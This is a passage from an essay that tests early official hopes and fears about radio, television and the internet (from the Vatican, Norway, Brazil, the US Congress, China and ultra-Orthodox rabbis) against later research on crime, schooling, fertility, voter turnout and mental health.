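American figures do not support the Sykes committee's forecast that heavy advertising would make radio unpopular. Advertising funded American stations, and Orben reports that Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. They might have liked radio even more without the advertisements, but the advertisements clearly did not defeat the purpose of broadcasting. The committee's other prediction, that advertising would lower the standard of programmes, cannot be tested because the committee did not say what a high standard was.

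Radio carried the Church's preaching to most of the world, as Pius XI had hoped, except in countries whose governments blocked it. The relays of his first speech showed this reach immediately, and Vatican Radio has served every pope since. We can't test whether the broadcasts converted anyone without comparing similar places that could and could not hear them. Wang's study comes closest to such a comparison. He found that Coughlin had more influence in counties with more Catholics, so a priest's authority could carry over the air, but Wang measured votes against Roosevelt rather than conversions.

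## How was television judged, and what did it do?

Like radio, television came into the home, and its early judges expected the pictures to make it more powerful than radio. Even so, the Vatican and Norway's parliament accepted it under supervision, and Brazil's military government subsidised it. An American task force blamed it for some of the country's violence. Researchers can measure television's effects much better than printing's, because stations opened town by town in an age of censuses, school tests and opinion polls. Their results give little support to the simplest fears and include several effects that none of these institutions had mentioned.

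### The Vatican's hopes and fears

Pius XII (1954) called television "precious and dangerous at the same time" in *I rapidi progressi*, a letter to the Italian bishops dated the first day of regular broadcasts in Italy. He noted that cinema, sport and work were drawing people away from home, and expected television to bring them back by giving the whole family decent recreation together. He also thought it would help schools and popular education, improve understanding between nations, and spread the Gospel.

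He also feared television because it was in the home. People chose to go to a cinema or a theatre, but television reached whole families at any hour. Most programmes were films and plays, and he thought too few of these met Christian standards. The keenest viewers were children, who he believed would imitate what they saw in their own lives, "consciously or unconsciously". Time's *The Poison as Before* translated the passage in which he feared that television would bring into the home "the same poison of materialism and hedonism" as the cinema.

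Pius therefore wanted the authorities to judge television more strictly than other public entertainment. He rejected appeals to artistic freedom, asked Catholics to report abuses, and proposed a central office to speak to broadcasters on the bishops' behalf. But he didn't want less television, and had used it himself at Easter 1949. On 6 June 1954 he spoke to viewers in seven European countries whose networks had just been linked for a joint broadcast. In that speech, *Radiomessaggio di Sua Santità Pio XII agli spettatori della televisione* (1954), he said he was pleased that the day was Pentecost, when the Church recalls St Peter's first sermon to the crowds.

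Three years later, Pius XII (1957) described his "high hopes" and "serious anxiety" in *Miranda Prorsus*, a letter to bishops everywhere about film, radio and television. He wrote that television could strengthen "the bonds of loyalty and love within the family circle", provided that nothing on the screen offended against those virtues. He compared a bad programme to an infection, which children can often avoid outside the home but not inside it. Broadcasters had replied to such criticism that they had hours to fill and that adults watched too. Pius admitted the difficulty but said that television had already done serious harm, the extent of which was hard to gauge. This claim doesn't count as a forecast because it described the present, and there was no way to check it.

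The Second Vatican Council, a gathering of the world's Catholic bishops, addressed the press, cinema, radio and television in a single decree, *Inter Mirifica* (1963). The bishops welcomed these media, lamented the harm their misuse "all too often" did, and asked governments to protect public morals and the young. They also said that prompt news keeps everyone informed about events and so helps them contribute to the common good.

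All three documents accept a new medium with conditions, but Pius and the council had no examiners like Leo X's and had to rely on governments, broadcasters and parents.

### Governments and doctors

When Norway's parliament debated a television service, opponents pointed in horror to "American conditions", according to BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017). Norway responded with a state service modelled on the BBC, with serious and educational programmes, which opened in 1960. This choice implies a prediction that public television could avoid the stupefying effects people blamed on commercial television.

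Brazil's military government, in power from 1964, welcomed television more clearly than any other official body described here. According to *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008), the government saw television as a way to integrate the country, create a national identity, develop markets and control political information. It subsidised credit for buying sets and favoured one network, Rede Globo, which began broadcasting in 1965.

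In the United States, worry about violent adolescents led to a Media Task Force in the late 1960s. Orben quotes its conclusion that television violence was "one major contributory factor which must be considered" in explaining the violence of American society. The task force was explaining violence that had already happened, so its claim is not quite a forecast. The claim is still worth checking, because nobody could directly observe whether television was a cause.

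The best-known medical judgment of television came in 2001, when the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended severe limits on viewing by preschool children. That was 29 years after the early window for television closed, much too late to count as a judgment of a new medium. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, write that concern about television's effect on young minds began almost as soon as broadcasting did, but the professional advice they cite is the 2001 recommendation.

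### Did television make people violent?

The American licence freeze, which kept some cities without television until after 1952, also let researchers test whether television affected crime. Hennigan, Heath and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*, compared places that got television in about 1951 with places that got it in about 1955. If television causes crime, crime should rise in the first group before the second has television, and then in the second when its stations open. A national crime wave would not produce that pattern, because it would reach both groups at the same time.

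Hennigan and colleagues used FBI figures and found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft. Larceny, which is theft without force or a break-in, did rise with television, in both groups and in both state and city figures. Imitation is an unlikely explanation, since crime shows of the time portrayed larceny much less often than violence. The researchers tentatively suggested that poorer viewers became frustrated by what they lacked, because early television was full of advertisements and middle-class and upper-class homes.

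Readers could find this result reassuring or alarming. The US Justice Department's library, summarizing a later version of the study (Hennigan, Heath and colleagues, 1984), describes the fear that television increased crime as "well founded", particularly for larceny. That is fair for crime in general, but the task force had blamed television for violence, and violent crime didn't rise.

The economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner draw the opposite conclusion from the same freeze in a chapter on the Freakonomics website. Before television, cities that got it early and cities that got it late had similar rates of violent crime, but by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early ones.

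Both findings could be correct. If television makes people violent by influencing them as small children, the effect would take ten or fifteen years to appear in crime figures, and a study of the years around a station's opening would miss it. But over a gap that long, other things could also have changed the crime rate. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the markets with television by 1951 had on average five times the population of the later ones, and incomes 24 per cent higher. Anything that made large cities more violent in the 1960s would therefore look like an effect of early television. It would also be surprising if getting television a few years earlier were enough to double violent crime.

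Television seems to reduce crime over periods of a few hours. In *Entertainment as Crime Prevention*, Copus and Laqueur (2019) compared Chicago's half-hourly crime reports during games played by the city's sports teams with reports from the same time, day and month when the teams were not playing. Crime was consistently lower during the games, and also during the Super Bowl and the basketball and baseball finals, probably because people watching a game are not committing crimes. The comparison does not measure the effects of years of viewing.

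Decades of research did not settle the dispute, partly because "the effect of television on violence" covers several different questions. Studies of what changed when a station opened can't isolate the effect of violent programmes, the task force's concern, because the station also brought comedies, advertisements and evenings indoors. Comparing children who watch more violence with children who watch less does isolate the programmes, but aggressive children may already prefer them. The chance to compare places with and without television also passed quickly, as 87 per cent of American households had a set by 1960.

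People alarmed by television also had reasons not to wait for better evidence. Orben points out that an important study by the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues, published before the task force met, had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors against minimising television's influence "simply because the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research". Doctors can reasonably advise caution before there is proof, but someone who reasons this way will not change their mind when a study finds no effect.

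The task force's claim can't be tested, because "major contributory factor" could mean a tenth of the violence or half of it, and no study has reliably measured the slow effect of violent programmes on violent crime. There is reasonable evidence that violence did not jump immediately when television arrived. The evidence would have partly supported a warning about petty theft instead.

### Schooling

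Gentzkow and Shapiro provided a much better test of the fear that television would damage young minds by comparing older and younger pupils from the same area. They used the 1965 scores of more than 300,000 children in the sixth, ninth and twelfth grades.

Each extra year of television before school raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on a scale like that of IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The true effect could be zero or slightly negative, but the data rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or roughly half a point.

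This is surprising, because children gave up a good deal to watch. In 1950 and 1951 a researcher compared 622 matched children in Boston with and without television. Those with television spent about an hour and a half more each day on all media combined, went to bed almost half an hour later, and did less homework and active play. In 1959 a team compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. They spent 33 minutes less playing and 13 minutes less sleeping than those in the other town, but much of the remaining viewing time came from radio, films and reading.

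Television's effect on children's test scores seems to have depended on what they would otherwise have been doing. The gains in verbal skills, reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that television often replaced activities that taught these children less. The effect was smaller, and may have been harmful, for children whose parents read to them a lot.

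These results cover only preschool viewing in the 1950s and test scores years later. Within those limits, they are evidence against the fear of lasting mental damage, and they partly support Pius XII's hope that television would help education. The benefit was small and went mostly to disadvantaged children. He had probably expected more, since he thought television would help schools directly.

### Family life and morals

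Pius was right that television would bring recreation back into the home. American households with a set were already watching for more than four and a half hours a day in 1950, and the Boston children with television went to fewer films. His further claim, that television would strengthen family bonds, cannot be tested because he made it conditional on wholesome programmes, so he could have blamed the programmes if families grew apart.

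The best evidence on whether viewers copy what they see comes from Brazil, where most of the population watched Globo's eight o'clock evening soap opera. La Ferrara and colleagues found that in 115 Globo soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. Brazilian women had an average of 5.8 children each in 1970 and 2.9 by 1991.

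Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, and governments granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours that had little to do with local birth rates. La Ferrara and colleagues found that Globo's coverage cut a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 6 per cent, which would turn 100 births per 1,000 women into about 94. Two more years of schooling would have had a similar effect. The drop was 11 per cent among women aged 35 to 44, with no clear effect on those under 25, so the soap operas seem to have persuaded women to stop having children sooner rather than start later.

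Birth rates were falling across Brazil for other reasons, including contraception and education, but several checks suggest that the soap operas contributed. Births in an area did not start to fall before Globo arrived. A rival network that relied on imported programmes, which Brazilians did not find realistic, had no significant effect. Globo's effect was stronger among women close in age to that year's main characters, and parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their babies after characters.

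The generals who promoted Globo wanted people to settle remote areas and protect the borders. They had no policy of limiting births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. But their censorship had driven some of Brazil's best writers into soap opera, and those writers used their plots to promote new ideas about women, work and marriage. The government hoped television would integrate the country, but whether it did can't be tested. Although Globo gave Brazilians of every class the same stories to follow, that doesn't show whether it made them feel more Brazilian.

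These soap operas were the kind of television Pius had feared. They regularly featured luxury, adultery and criticism of religious values, and early American television, with its advertisements and wealthy homes, was materialistic too. He was right that materialism and hedonism would enter the home, at least in what people could watch in those two countries. He was only partly right that the young would imitate the screen, because the clearest imitators were women in their thirties and forties. Whether smaller families were a moral loss is a separate question, and many of those women would have disagreed with him about it.

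He also expected television to provide decent recreation, and recent evidence suggests that viewers do benefit from it. West Germany banned private television until the 1980s on the ground that there were too few frequencies. When the ban ended, a few transmitters happened to have a spare frequency, so people in some areas could watch the new channels years before others. In *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same people over time and found that those who gained the channels watched more, became more satisfied with their lives, and were no less healthy. Earlier studies had linked heavy viewing with unhappiness, but that may be because unhappy people watch more. West Germans already had public channels, so the result only concerns the effect of additional television.

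### Voters and the news

American broadcasters had high hopes for television in politics. In 1962 Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, called it a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". This was his own view, but a year later the bishops at the Vatican Council made a similar claim about news.

In the United States the opposite happened. Gentzkow compared turnout in more than 3,000 counties as television reached them. Television cut turnout in midterm congressional elections by 2 per cent per decade, enough to account for half of the decline since the 1950s. In presidential years the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

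Gentzkow attributes the fall in turnout to people switching from newspapers and radio, which covered local politics, to television, which mostly didn't. In a national survey from 1952, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. He also found that turnout in midterm elections fell more where a station served many congressional districts and could cover each contest only briefly.

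Norway's state television had a different effect. Mountains made it slow and expensive to extend the signal, so neighbouring communities often got it at different times. BI Norwegian Business School reports that turnout rose modestly when television arrived, by about the same amount in national and local elections. Norwegians switched from radio to television for political news, kept their newspaper subscriptions and discussed politics more.

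Commercial television later reduced voter turnout in Norway, as opponents of "American conditions" might have expected. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy*, studied the spread of cable after Norway opened up broadcasting in 1981. They found that turnout in municipal elections was lower in places where more homes had cable, and that people there got less political information from the media.

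Evidence from Canada contradicts the idea that public television is good for democracy and commercial television is bad for it. In the 1950s the Canadian government allowed only one station, public or private, in each of the early markets. The government wanted television to build a shared national consciousness, so the public stations concentrated on national programmes, while the private ones also carried local news. Voter turnout fell by 2.1 percentage points in districts with public television and did not change in those with private television, according to a 2026 study by Mathias Bühler and Andrew Dickens, which 190researchblog summarises in *National Content, Local Consequences*.

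Members of parliament from the districts with public stations adapted as well, speaking less about local matters and voting with their party more often. The advantage of already holding the seat grew by about 11 per cent, apparently because voters who knew less about their own candidates had less reason to replace the incumbent.

Television's effect in all these countries seems to have depended on whether people still got local political news once they had television. In Canada private stations provided it, and in Norway newspapers did. In the United States, many people stopped reading the newspapers that had provided it. These cases partly support the council's claim that news media help citizens contribute to the common good, since television helped citizens do so in Norway but hindered them in the United States and in parts of Canada.

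Norway chose a state service in the apparent expectation that it would avoid television's stupefying effects. Turnout supports that prediction, if it is a fair measure of what people meant by those effects. But the Canadian stations show that public ownership was not enough by itself. The Norwegian service may have succeeded partly because it did not draw readers away from newspapers.

### Effects that nobody in authority mentioned

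None of these institutions foresaw that television would reduce voter turnout in America or lead Brazilians to have fewer children. They thought mostly about what programmes might teach, especially violent or indecent ones. But television also affected people by taking time from other activities, even when the programmes were harmless.

Television led some people to give up work. In *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (American Economic Association, 2025), the economists George Fenton and Felix Koenig combined social security records with the dates and signals of American television stations in the 1940s and 1950s. They found that employment among people over 50 fell by about 0.3 percentage points after a station opened, and continued to fall in later years. People retired about two months earlier on average. Younger workers hardly changed their behaviour, presumably because they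 could not afford to stop working. Two months is a small change for one person but a large one across a whole workforce, and those who retired may have welcomed it.

Television also seems to have made members of the US House of Representatives less ideologically extreme. Campante and Hojman report this effect in *Media and Polarization*, and they found that radio had been associated with less polarisation too. These findings are hard to reconcile with a general belief that new media divide people, although they concern elected politicians in an age of very few channels.

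Light entertainment had political effects in Italy. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached some areas earlier than others in the early 1980s, when it showed only entertainment. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first stood for office in 1994 and in the next four elections. Most of the effect came from the very young and the old, who watched the most. People who had watched as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults.

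This finding resembles Pius XII's warning to Italy's bishops about "fatuity" as well as hedonism, but he was worried about purity, not voters' judgment, and he wrote almost thirty years before Mediaset existed. The finding also seems to conflict with the American test scores, though the two studies differ in the programmes, the ages of the viewers and what children would otherwise have done.

Researchers also disagree about how the Italian effect came about. Durante and colleagues think poor programmes left viewers more open to populist rhetoric. In *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Angelucci and De Sio (2023) argue that the programmes passed on a set of values. They conclude that regulators concerned with political balance should look beyond news and talk shows, which would mean giving game shows and soap operas as much attention as the news.

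## How was the internet judged, and what did it do?

By the end of 1994 both the United States and the European Union had plans to bring the internet to everyone, and the plans' backers promised economic growth, better schools and stronger democracy. American legislators worried about pornography, the governments of China and Singapore about political order, and ultra-Orthodox rabbis about the survival of their communities. The economic promises have held up better than the political ones, and several of these fears were about real effects.

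### Plans for an information highway

The Clinton administration published its plan, *The National Information Infrastructure*, in 1993. Officials predicted that people would be able to live almost anywhere and "telecommute" to their offices, that the best schools and teachers would be available to every student, and that health services would be online "when and where you needed them". They also promised good jobs and economic growth. Private firms would build the network, while the government would make sure everyone could afford to use it.

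Vice-President Al Gore took the plan abroad. In a speech in Buenos Aires, Gore (1994) predicted "a new Athenian Age of democracy". He argued by analogy with computers. Older machines passed every problem through one central processor, while newer machines divided each problem among thousands of small processors. He said communism had collapsed because the centre made all the decisions. In a democracy, he argued, each citizen works on a small piece of the problem, and votes combine the answers. Citizens need information and free speech to do this, and he expected the network to provide more of both. The next year, he presented Gutenberg's press as a precedent in a speech to ministers from the leading industrial countries, published by the White House (1995).

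European leaders asked a group led by Martin Bangemann, a member of the European Commission, for advice. Its report, the European Commission's *Europe and the global information society* (1994), urged the Union to "put its faith in market mechanisms". The members included the heads of Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and IBM Europe, whose companies hoped to sell the equipment. They expected a more caring society, cheaper government and an almost unlimited choice of entertainment on demand, and they quoted the Commission's forecast of "large numbers of new jobs". They warned that countries that hesitated could face "disastrous declines in investment" in less than a decade. The main risk they saw was a two-tier society in which only some people had the new technology and felt comfortable using it.

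In a 1997 framework for electronic commerce, White House officials wrote that the internet "democratizes societies" and forecast that online trade could reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century". They wanted governments to leave this trade largely alone, because any rules would probably be out of date by the time they took effect.

### Growth, jobs and schools

The forecast about commerce was cautious and proved correct. The US Census Bureau estimates that Americans alone spent more than $25 billion with online retailers in 2000. Officials also said that online commerce would reach its full potential only if governments did not regulate it. Nobody can test that claim, because nobody knows what the full potential was. But China became the world's largest market for online shopping while controlling the internet more tightly than almost any other country. For many years,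 though, it restricted online speech much more than online trade.

Gore also said that the network could add hundreds of billions of dollars to world growth. That was about 1 per cent of the world economy at the time, so the target was modest. *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck and colleagues, 2011) studied 25 rich countries between 1996 and 2007. Countries that already had extensive telephone and cable television networks could introduce broadband sooner, so the economists used those networks as an instrumental variable. They found that 10 more broadband subscribers per 100 people raised annual growth in income per head by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

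That estimate is probably too high. It implies that a country going from no subscribers to 20 per 100 people would grow about two or three percentage points faster every year, and growth in rich countries as a group did not rise that much. Still, even a much smaller effect would pass Gore's threshold, so his claim holds up.

The Commission's forecast of new jobs also proved correct as worded, because it covered only the jobs that new services would create, not those they would destroy in shops, travel agencies and newspapers. The Bangemann group's warning about investment cannot be tested, because it applied to countries that hesitated, and all the large European economies opened their telephone markets to competition within a few years.

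The officials of 1993 were partly right about telecommuting, but it took much longer than they implied. In *The Evolution of Work from Home*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) estimate that full days worked at home made up 28 per cent of paid American workdays in 2023, about four times the 2019 share. The increase came only after a pandemic forced employers to try telecommuting, and many jobs still can't be done remotely.

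The claim about schools is also true if "available" means only that students can find the material. Leading universities have put many courses online for anyone to follow. But access alone did little for learning. From 1998 the American government subsidised internet connections in schools, with larger subsidies for poorer ones. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, found that the subsidies connected many more Californian classrooms but had no measurable effect on test scores.

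The fear of a two-tier society was partly borne out in Europe, where a divide appeared and then narrowed. In the 1990s the Bangemann group counted 22 computers for every 100 people in Britain but only 10 in Europe as a whole. Nearly all households in the European Union are now online, although many older people still find the technology hard to use. Worldwide, more than two billion people remain offline.

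### An Athenian age?

*Political Effects of the Internet and Social Media* (Zhuravskaya, Petrova and Enikolopov, 2020) reviews the research. Broadband at first reduced voter turnout in several European countries, much as television had in the United States, probably for similar reasons. Social media later made it easier to organise protests. In Russia, cities where more people had joined the social network VKontakte had more and larger demonstrations in 2011.

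The broadest evidence comes from mobile internet. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of third-generation (3G) mobile coverage with a survey of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compared changes in opinion between regions of the same country as coverage spread. Approval of government fell where 3G arrived, and people became more likely to think their government was corrupt.

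Some of this was what Gore had hoped for. After reporters published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, people in countries whose politicians were involved became more likely to see corruption if their region had 3G. Citizens had information their governments would have preferred to hide, and in Europe they used it to vote against parties in office. But the votes went to populist parties that campaigned against the whole political establishment, while other opposition parties gained nothing. A network that helps people discover a government's faults doesn't necessarily help them agree on a better one. Gore's comparison with computers left out the need for agreement, since processors working on the same problem are given the same goal, unlike voters.

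His claim that citizens would take a greater part in decisions has proved partly true, more for protests than for voting. His larger claim, that the network would strengthen democracies, has not been borne out. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted more autocracies than democracies in 2024 for the first time in two decades, though the internet may not have caused that decline.

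### Control in Singapore and China

Singapore accepted the internet with conditions. In July 1996 the regulator, the Singapore Broadcasting Authority, issued rules that it described in *SBA Safeguards Community Interest Through Internet Regulation* (1996). Every provider automatically received a licence and had to follow its terms. Political parties, and groups that discussed Singapore's politics or religion on the web, also had to register. The regulator banned pornography, mockery of any race or religion, and anything that tended to bring the government "into hatred or contempt".

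Singapore's regulator admitted that it could not fully control the internet, and asked providers to block only the sites it named. IMDA's *Internet Code of Practice* (1997) replaced these first rules a year later. Officials predicted that regulation would help Singapore become an information hub. It did become one, so the rules didn't prevent it, but nobody can test whether they helped.

China went further. The State Council's *Provisional Computer Information Network International Interconnection Management Regulations* (1997), first issued in February 1996, governed connections to networks abroad. In December 1997 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, added a list of forbidden content in its *Computer Information Network International Interconnection Security Protection Management Rules* (1997). The rules banned people from reading as well as publishing anything that incited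 subversion, spread rumours or harmed "the prestige of State organs". Providers had to register their users, delete forbidden material and report it to the police within 24 hours. They faced fines of up to 50,000 yuan and could lose their connection for six months.

The ministry said its purpose was to protect public order and social stability, which implies that it expected an uncontrolled internet to weaken the state's hold on its citizens. Many foreign observers thought control was hopeless. Kozik, in *Status of the Computer Network Security Activities*, compared the controls to the Great Wall, which had failed to keep out the Mongols, and reported that many China experts expected them to fail too.

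Early predictions that the internet would defeat censorship were mostly wrong. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students at two Beijing universities free software that let them reach blocked sites. Nearly half never used it, and the rest rarely used it to read foreign news. When the researchers also rewarded students for learning what was in that news, many kept reading after the rewards stopped, and they became more critical of the government. Censorship therefore worked partly because few people tried to get around it, and the information they missed would have changed their minds.

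The results for 3G also support the ministry's prediction. Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet reduced approval of governments only where the state did not censor it. The comparison is imperfect because countries that censor differ in other ways, and people there may hide their opinions from pollsters. But together with the Beijing experiment, it is good evidence that the Chinese authorities had identified a real threat to their power.

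### Pornography and the American courts

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "indecent" material to a person under 18, or displaying "patently offensive" material about sex or excretion where a child could see it. This was a limited alarm from a government that was also promoting the internet. The American Library Association sued to stop the law, and according to Media Coalition, the courts combined the librarians' case with one from the American Civil Liberties Union.

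In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down both provisions. Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* reproduces much of the opinion. The justices agreed that the government could protect children, but found the law so vague that it might cover a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape. Senders also had no reliable way to tell how old a reader was. Under the law, anyone who wrote to a chat group of a hundred people would have to assume it included a child, so adults could say to one another only what was fit for children.

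The government had also argued that indecent material was driving "countless citizens" away from the internet, even though it expected the number of users to rise from 40 million to 200 million by 1999. The number of users did grow as forecast, contrary to the claim that pornography would hold growth back.

The court also made a prediction when it accepted a lower court's finding that "a reasonably effective method" for parents to block sexual material would soon be widely available. This was only partly borne out. Filters became common, but *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) found that they made almost no practical difference to what European teenagers saw.

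The justices also relied on testimony that the odds were "slim" of coming across a sexual site by accident. That testimony described the internet in 1996, and it did not stay true for long. Finkelhor, Mitchell and Wolak (2000), in *Online Victimization*, surveyed 1,501 Americans aged 10 to 17 who regularly used the internet. In the year before the survey, one in four had seen sexual pictures they had not looked for.

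Congress was therefore right that children would encounter pornography online. Whether it harmed them is much harder to establish, because researchers can't deliberately expose children to it, and children who seek it out differ in other ways from those who don't. The law has since moved towards Congress's position. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for adult sites in 2025, according to FIRE's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

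### The rabbis' ban

Ultra-Orthodox rabbis in Israel raised the strongest alarm of the period. In January 2000 more than 30 of them forbade internet connections at home, according to The Forward's *War on Internet Is a Fight the Rabbis Can't Win*. A religious court had ruled that the web endangered the sanctity of Israel "in a way no other threat has", as translated in the Los Angeles Times' *Israel's Ultra-Orthodox Jews Sound a Call to Arms*. Jewish Journal (2001) reported that the rabbis considered the internet a thousand times more dangerous than television, which most of their followers had already given up. Leading American rabbis joined the warning, which described a terrible danger to "the continuation of the generations", as quoted in Kahn's *Gedolei HaTorah in America Join Gedolei HaTorah of Eretz Yisroel's Internet Warning* (2000).

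Even under this ban, the rabbis allowed computers for work because many ultra-Orthodox families earned their living with them, according to The Irish Times' *Surfing the web is not for devout, ultra-Orthodox rabbis warn*. JTA reported that some leaders had not signed the ban, including Ovadia Yosef, the spiritual leader of the Shas party. Some observers thought he considered the internet unstoppable. Rabbis had also banned radio in the 1940s but eventually given up, while the ban on television held much better, according to a second JTA report.

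The ban on the internet slowly failed among adults. The University of Washington's *Study shows how religious group fended off the internet then adapted it* (2004) describes research on the online records of 14,000 ultra-Orthodox users. The researchers had been almost certain that the community would reject the internet, but they found that members had "modified it to meet their own needs". The rabbis later extended the ban to sites made for their own community and threatened stricter penalties, but large numbers stayed online. By the time the Israel Democracy Institute published *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online*, most of the community was online.

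The Haredi community has kept growing, mainly because its families are large, and there is no sign that the internet has broken the succession of generations. But the ban may have worked for the young, who mattered most to that prediction. Wrobel reports in *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* that their access remains limited. The warning can't be tested without comparing the Haredim to a similar community that let its children use the internet freely. The ban did damage the rabbis' authority, because so many of their followers openly ignored it.

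### The Vatican on division and the news

The Catholic Church was much more welcoming. In February 2002 a Vatican official told journalists that the internet was an opportunity and a challenge, "not a threat" (Vatican, 2002). In *The Church and Internet* (2002), the Pontifical Council for Social Communications told Church leaders that holding back from fear of technology was "not acceptable". The council expected the web to help the Church reach young people, the housebound and those in remote places, but insisted that the web could not replace worship in person.

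In 2002 the Pontifical Council for Social Communications worried that readers of unofficial sites calling themselves Catholic might mistake eccentric doctrine for the Church's own. Leo X had responded to a similar problem in 1515 by requiring every printer to submit texts to an examiner. The Council suggested voluntary certificates for sound websites, and in a companion document, *Ethics in Internet* (2002), it opposed government censorship before publication.

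That document contains the most far-sighted warnings of the early years, although officials worded many of them so carefully that it is hard to say whether they proved right. They wrote that the internet could divide people into "mutually suspicious groups" by politics, race, religion or age. They feared that users would customise their information until they had shut out unfamiliar ideas, and asked whether the future audience would be "a multitude of audiences of one". They also wrote that long immersion in cyberspace "may be damaging to some", a claim that can't be tested because almost any evidence would fit it.

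Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* that about half of what the typical American user saw on Facebook came from people and pages with similar politics. For three months around the 2020 election, they cut such material by about a third for a random group of users, whose political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo habits formed over years, and Facebook is only one source of information. But the result suggests that seeing less of the other side is not the main reason Americans dislike each other. As the Vatican feared, people do see many like-minded sources online, but the effect on their opinions is smaller than its officials expected.

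The Vatican also blamed online competition and round-the-clock publishing for "an apparent decline in serious reporting". The decline was already visible, so this wasn't a forecast. The Vatican was right that serious reporting was declining, but a large part of the damage came from the loss of classified advertisements, which had paid for much of American newspapers' reporting. Craigslist, a website that began in 1995, let people post most of these ads for free.

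*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2024) estimates how Craigslist affected newspapers and their readers. It uses the fact that the site reached different cities in different years, and that some newspapers depended more than others on classified advertising. After Craigslist arrived, papers that relied heavily on these advertisements cut more of their newsroom staff, especially editors who covered politics, and printed less political news. Their readers did not make up for this with news from other sources. They also became more likely to vote for the same party in every contest, as one would expect if they knew less about individual candidates. Television had affected American voters in a similar way fifty years earlier. None of the official plans for the internet warned that free online classified advertisements could weaken local democracy.

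### Loneliness and mental health

Early on, psychologists thought they had found a serious harm. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in Pittsburgh through their first year or two online, after the researchers gave their families computers and internet connections. Heavier users talked less with their families, had slightly smaller social circles and became lonelier and more depressed. The effects were small, and the study had no comparison group of families without the internet.

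When Kraut and colleagues retested their warning in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), they reported that most of the harm among the Pittsburgh families had faded. In a second group, who had recently bought a computer or a television, those who used the internet more generally became more sociable and happier. Outgoing people gained the most, while shy people and those with few friends tended to do worse. One likely reason the results changed is that many more of the users' friends and relatives were online by then. The researchers spoke for themselves, not for an institution, but their original warning would have been a poor guide for any institution that acted on it.

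Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared health survey answers from students at colleges that got Facebook earlier with those from students at colleges that got it later. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Symptoms of depression and anxiety rose the most. They think the main cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

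This is the best evidence of harm, but it concerns college students using an early website without a news feed or a phone app. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave one of the two networks for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. But a person who leaves a network still lives among people who use it, so the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone left.

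The sharpest dispute is about teenagers' mental health. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. Orben places the worry about social media in the same cycle as earlier worries about radio and television, and adds that critics can always reply that the real harm will take longer to appear.

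A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people, and a teenager who has no social media may still suffer if classmates organise their lives on it. But the timing of a national trend is weak evidence, because so much else changes in the same years. That objection applies equally to arguments that the internet is harmless. Thierer (2013) wrote in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* that there was "no evidence" that the internet was causing society more trouble than earlier technologies had. He cited falling rates of youth crime, drug abuse and suicide from a paper he had published in 2006. Youth suicide in the United States started to rise soon afterwards. Neither the fall nor the rise shows whether the internet was harmful.

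Governments have begun to act without waiting for researchers to agree. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to require the main social networks to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for companies that don't try. Denmark and Malaysia had already announced plans for their own age limits. These laws came about twenty years after Facebook opened, so they are reactions to a medium in daily use, not early forecasts. Unlike the American law of 1996, they keep children off a service regardless of what people post there.

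### Too ready a welcome, or alarm about the wrong harms?

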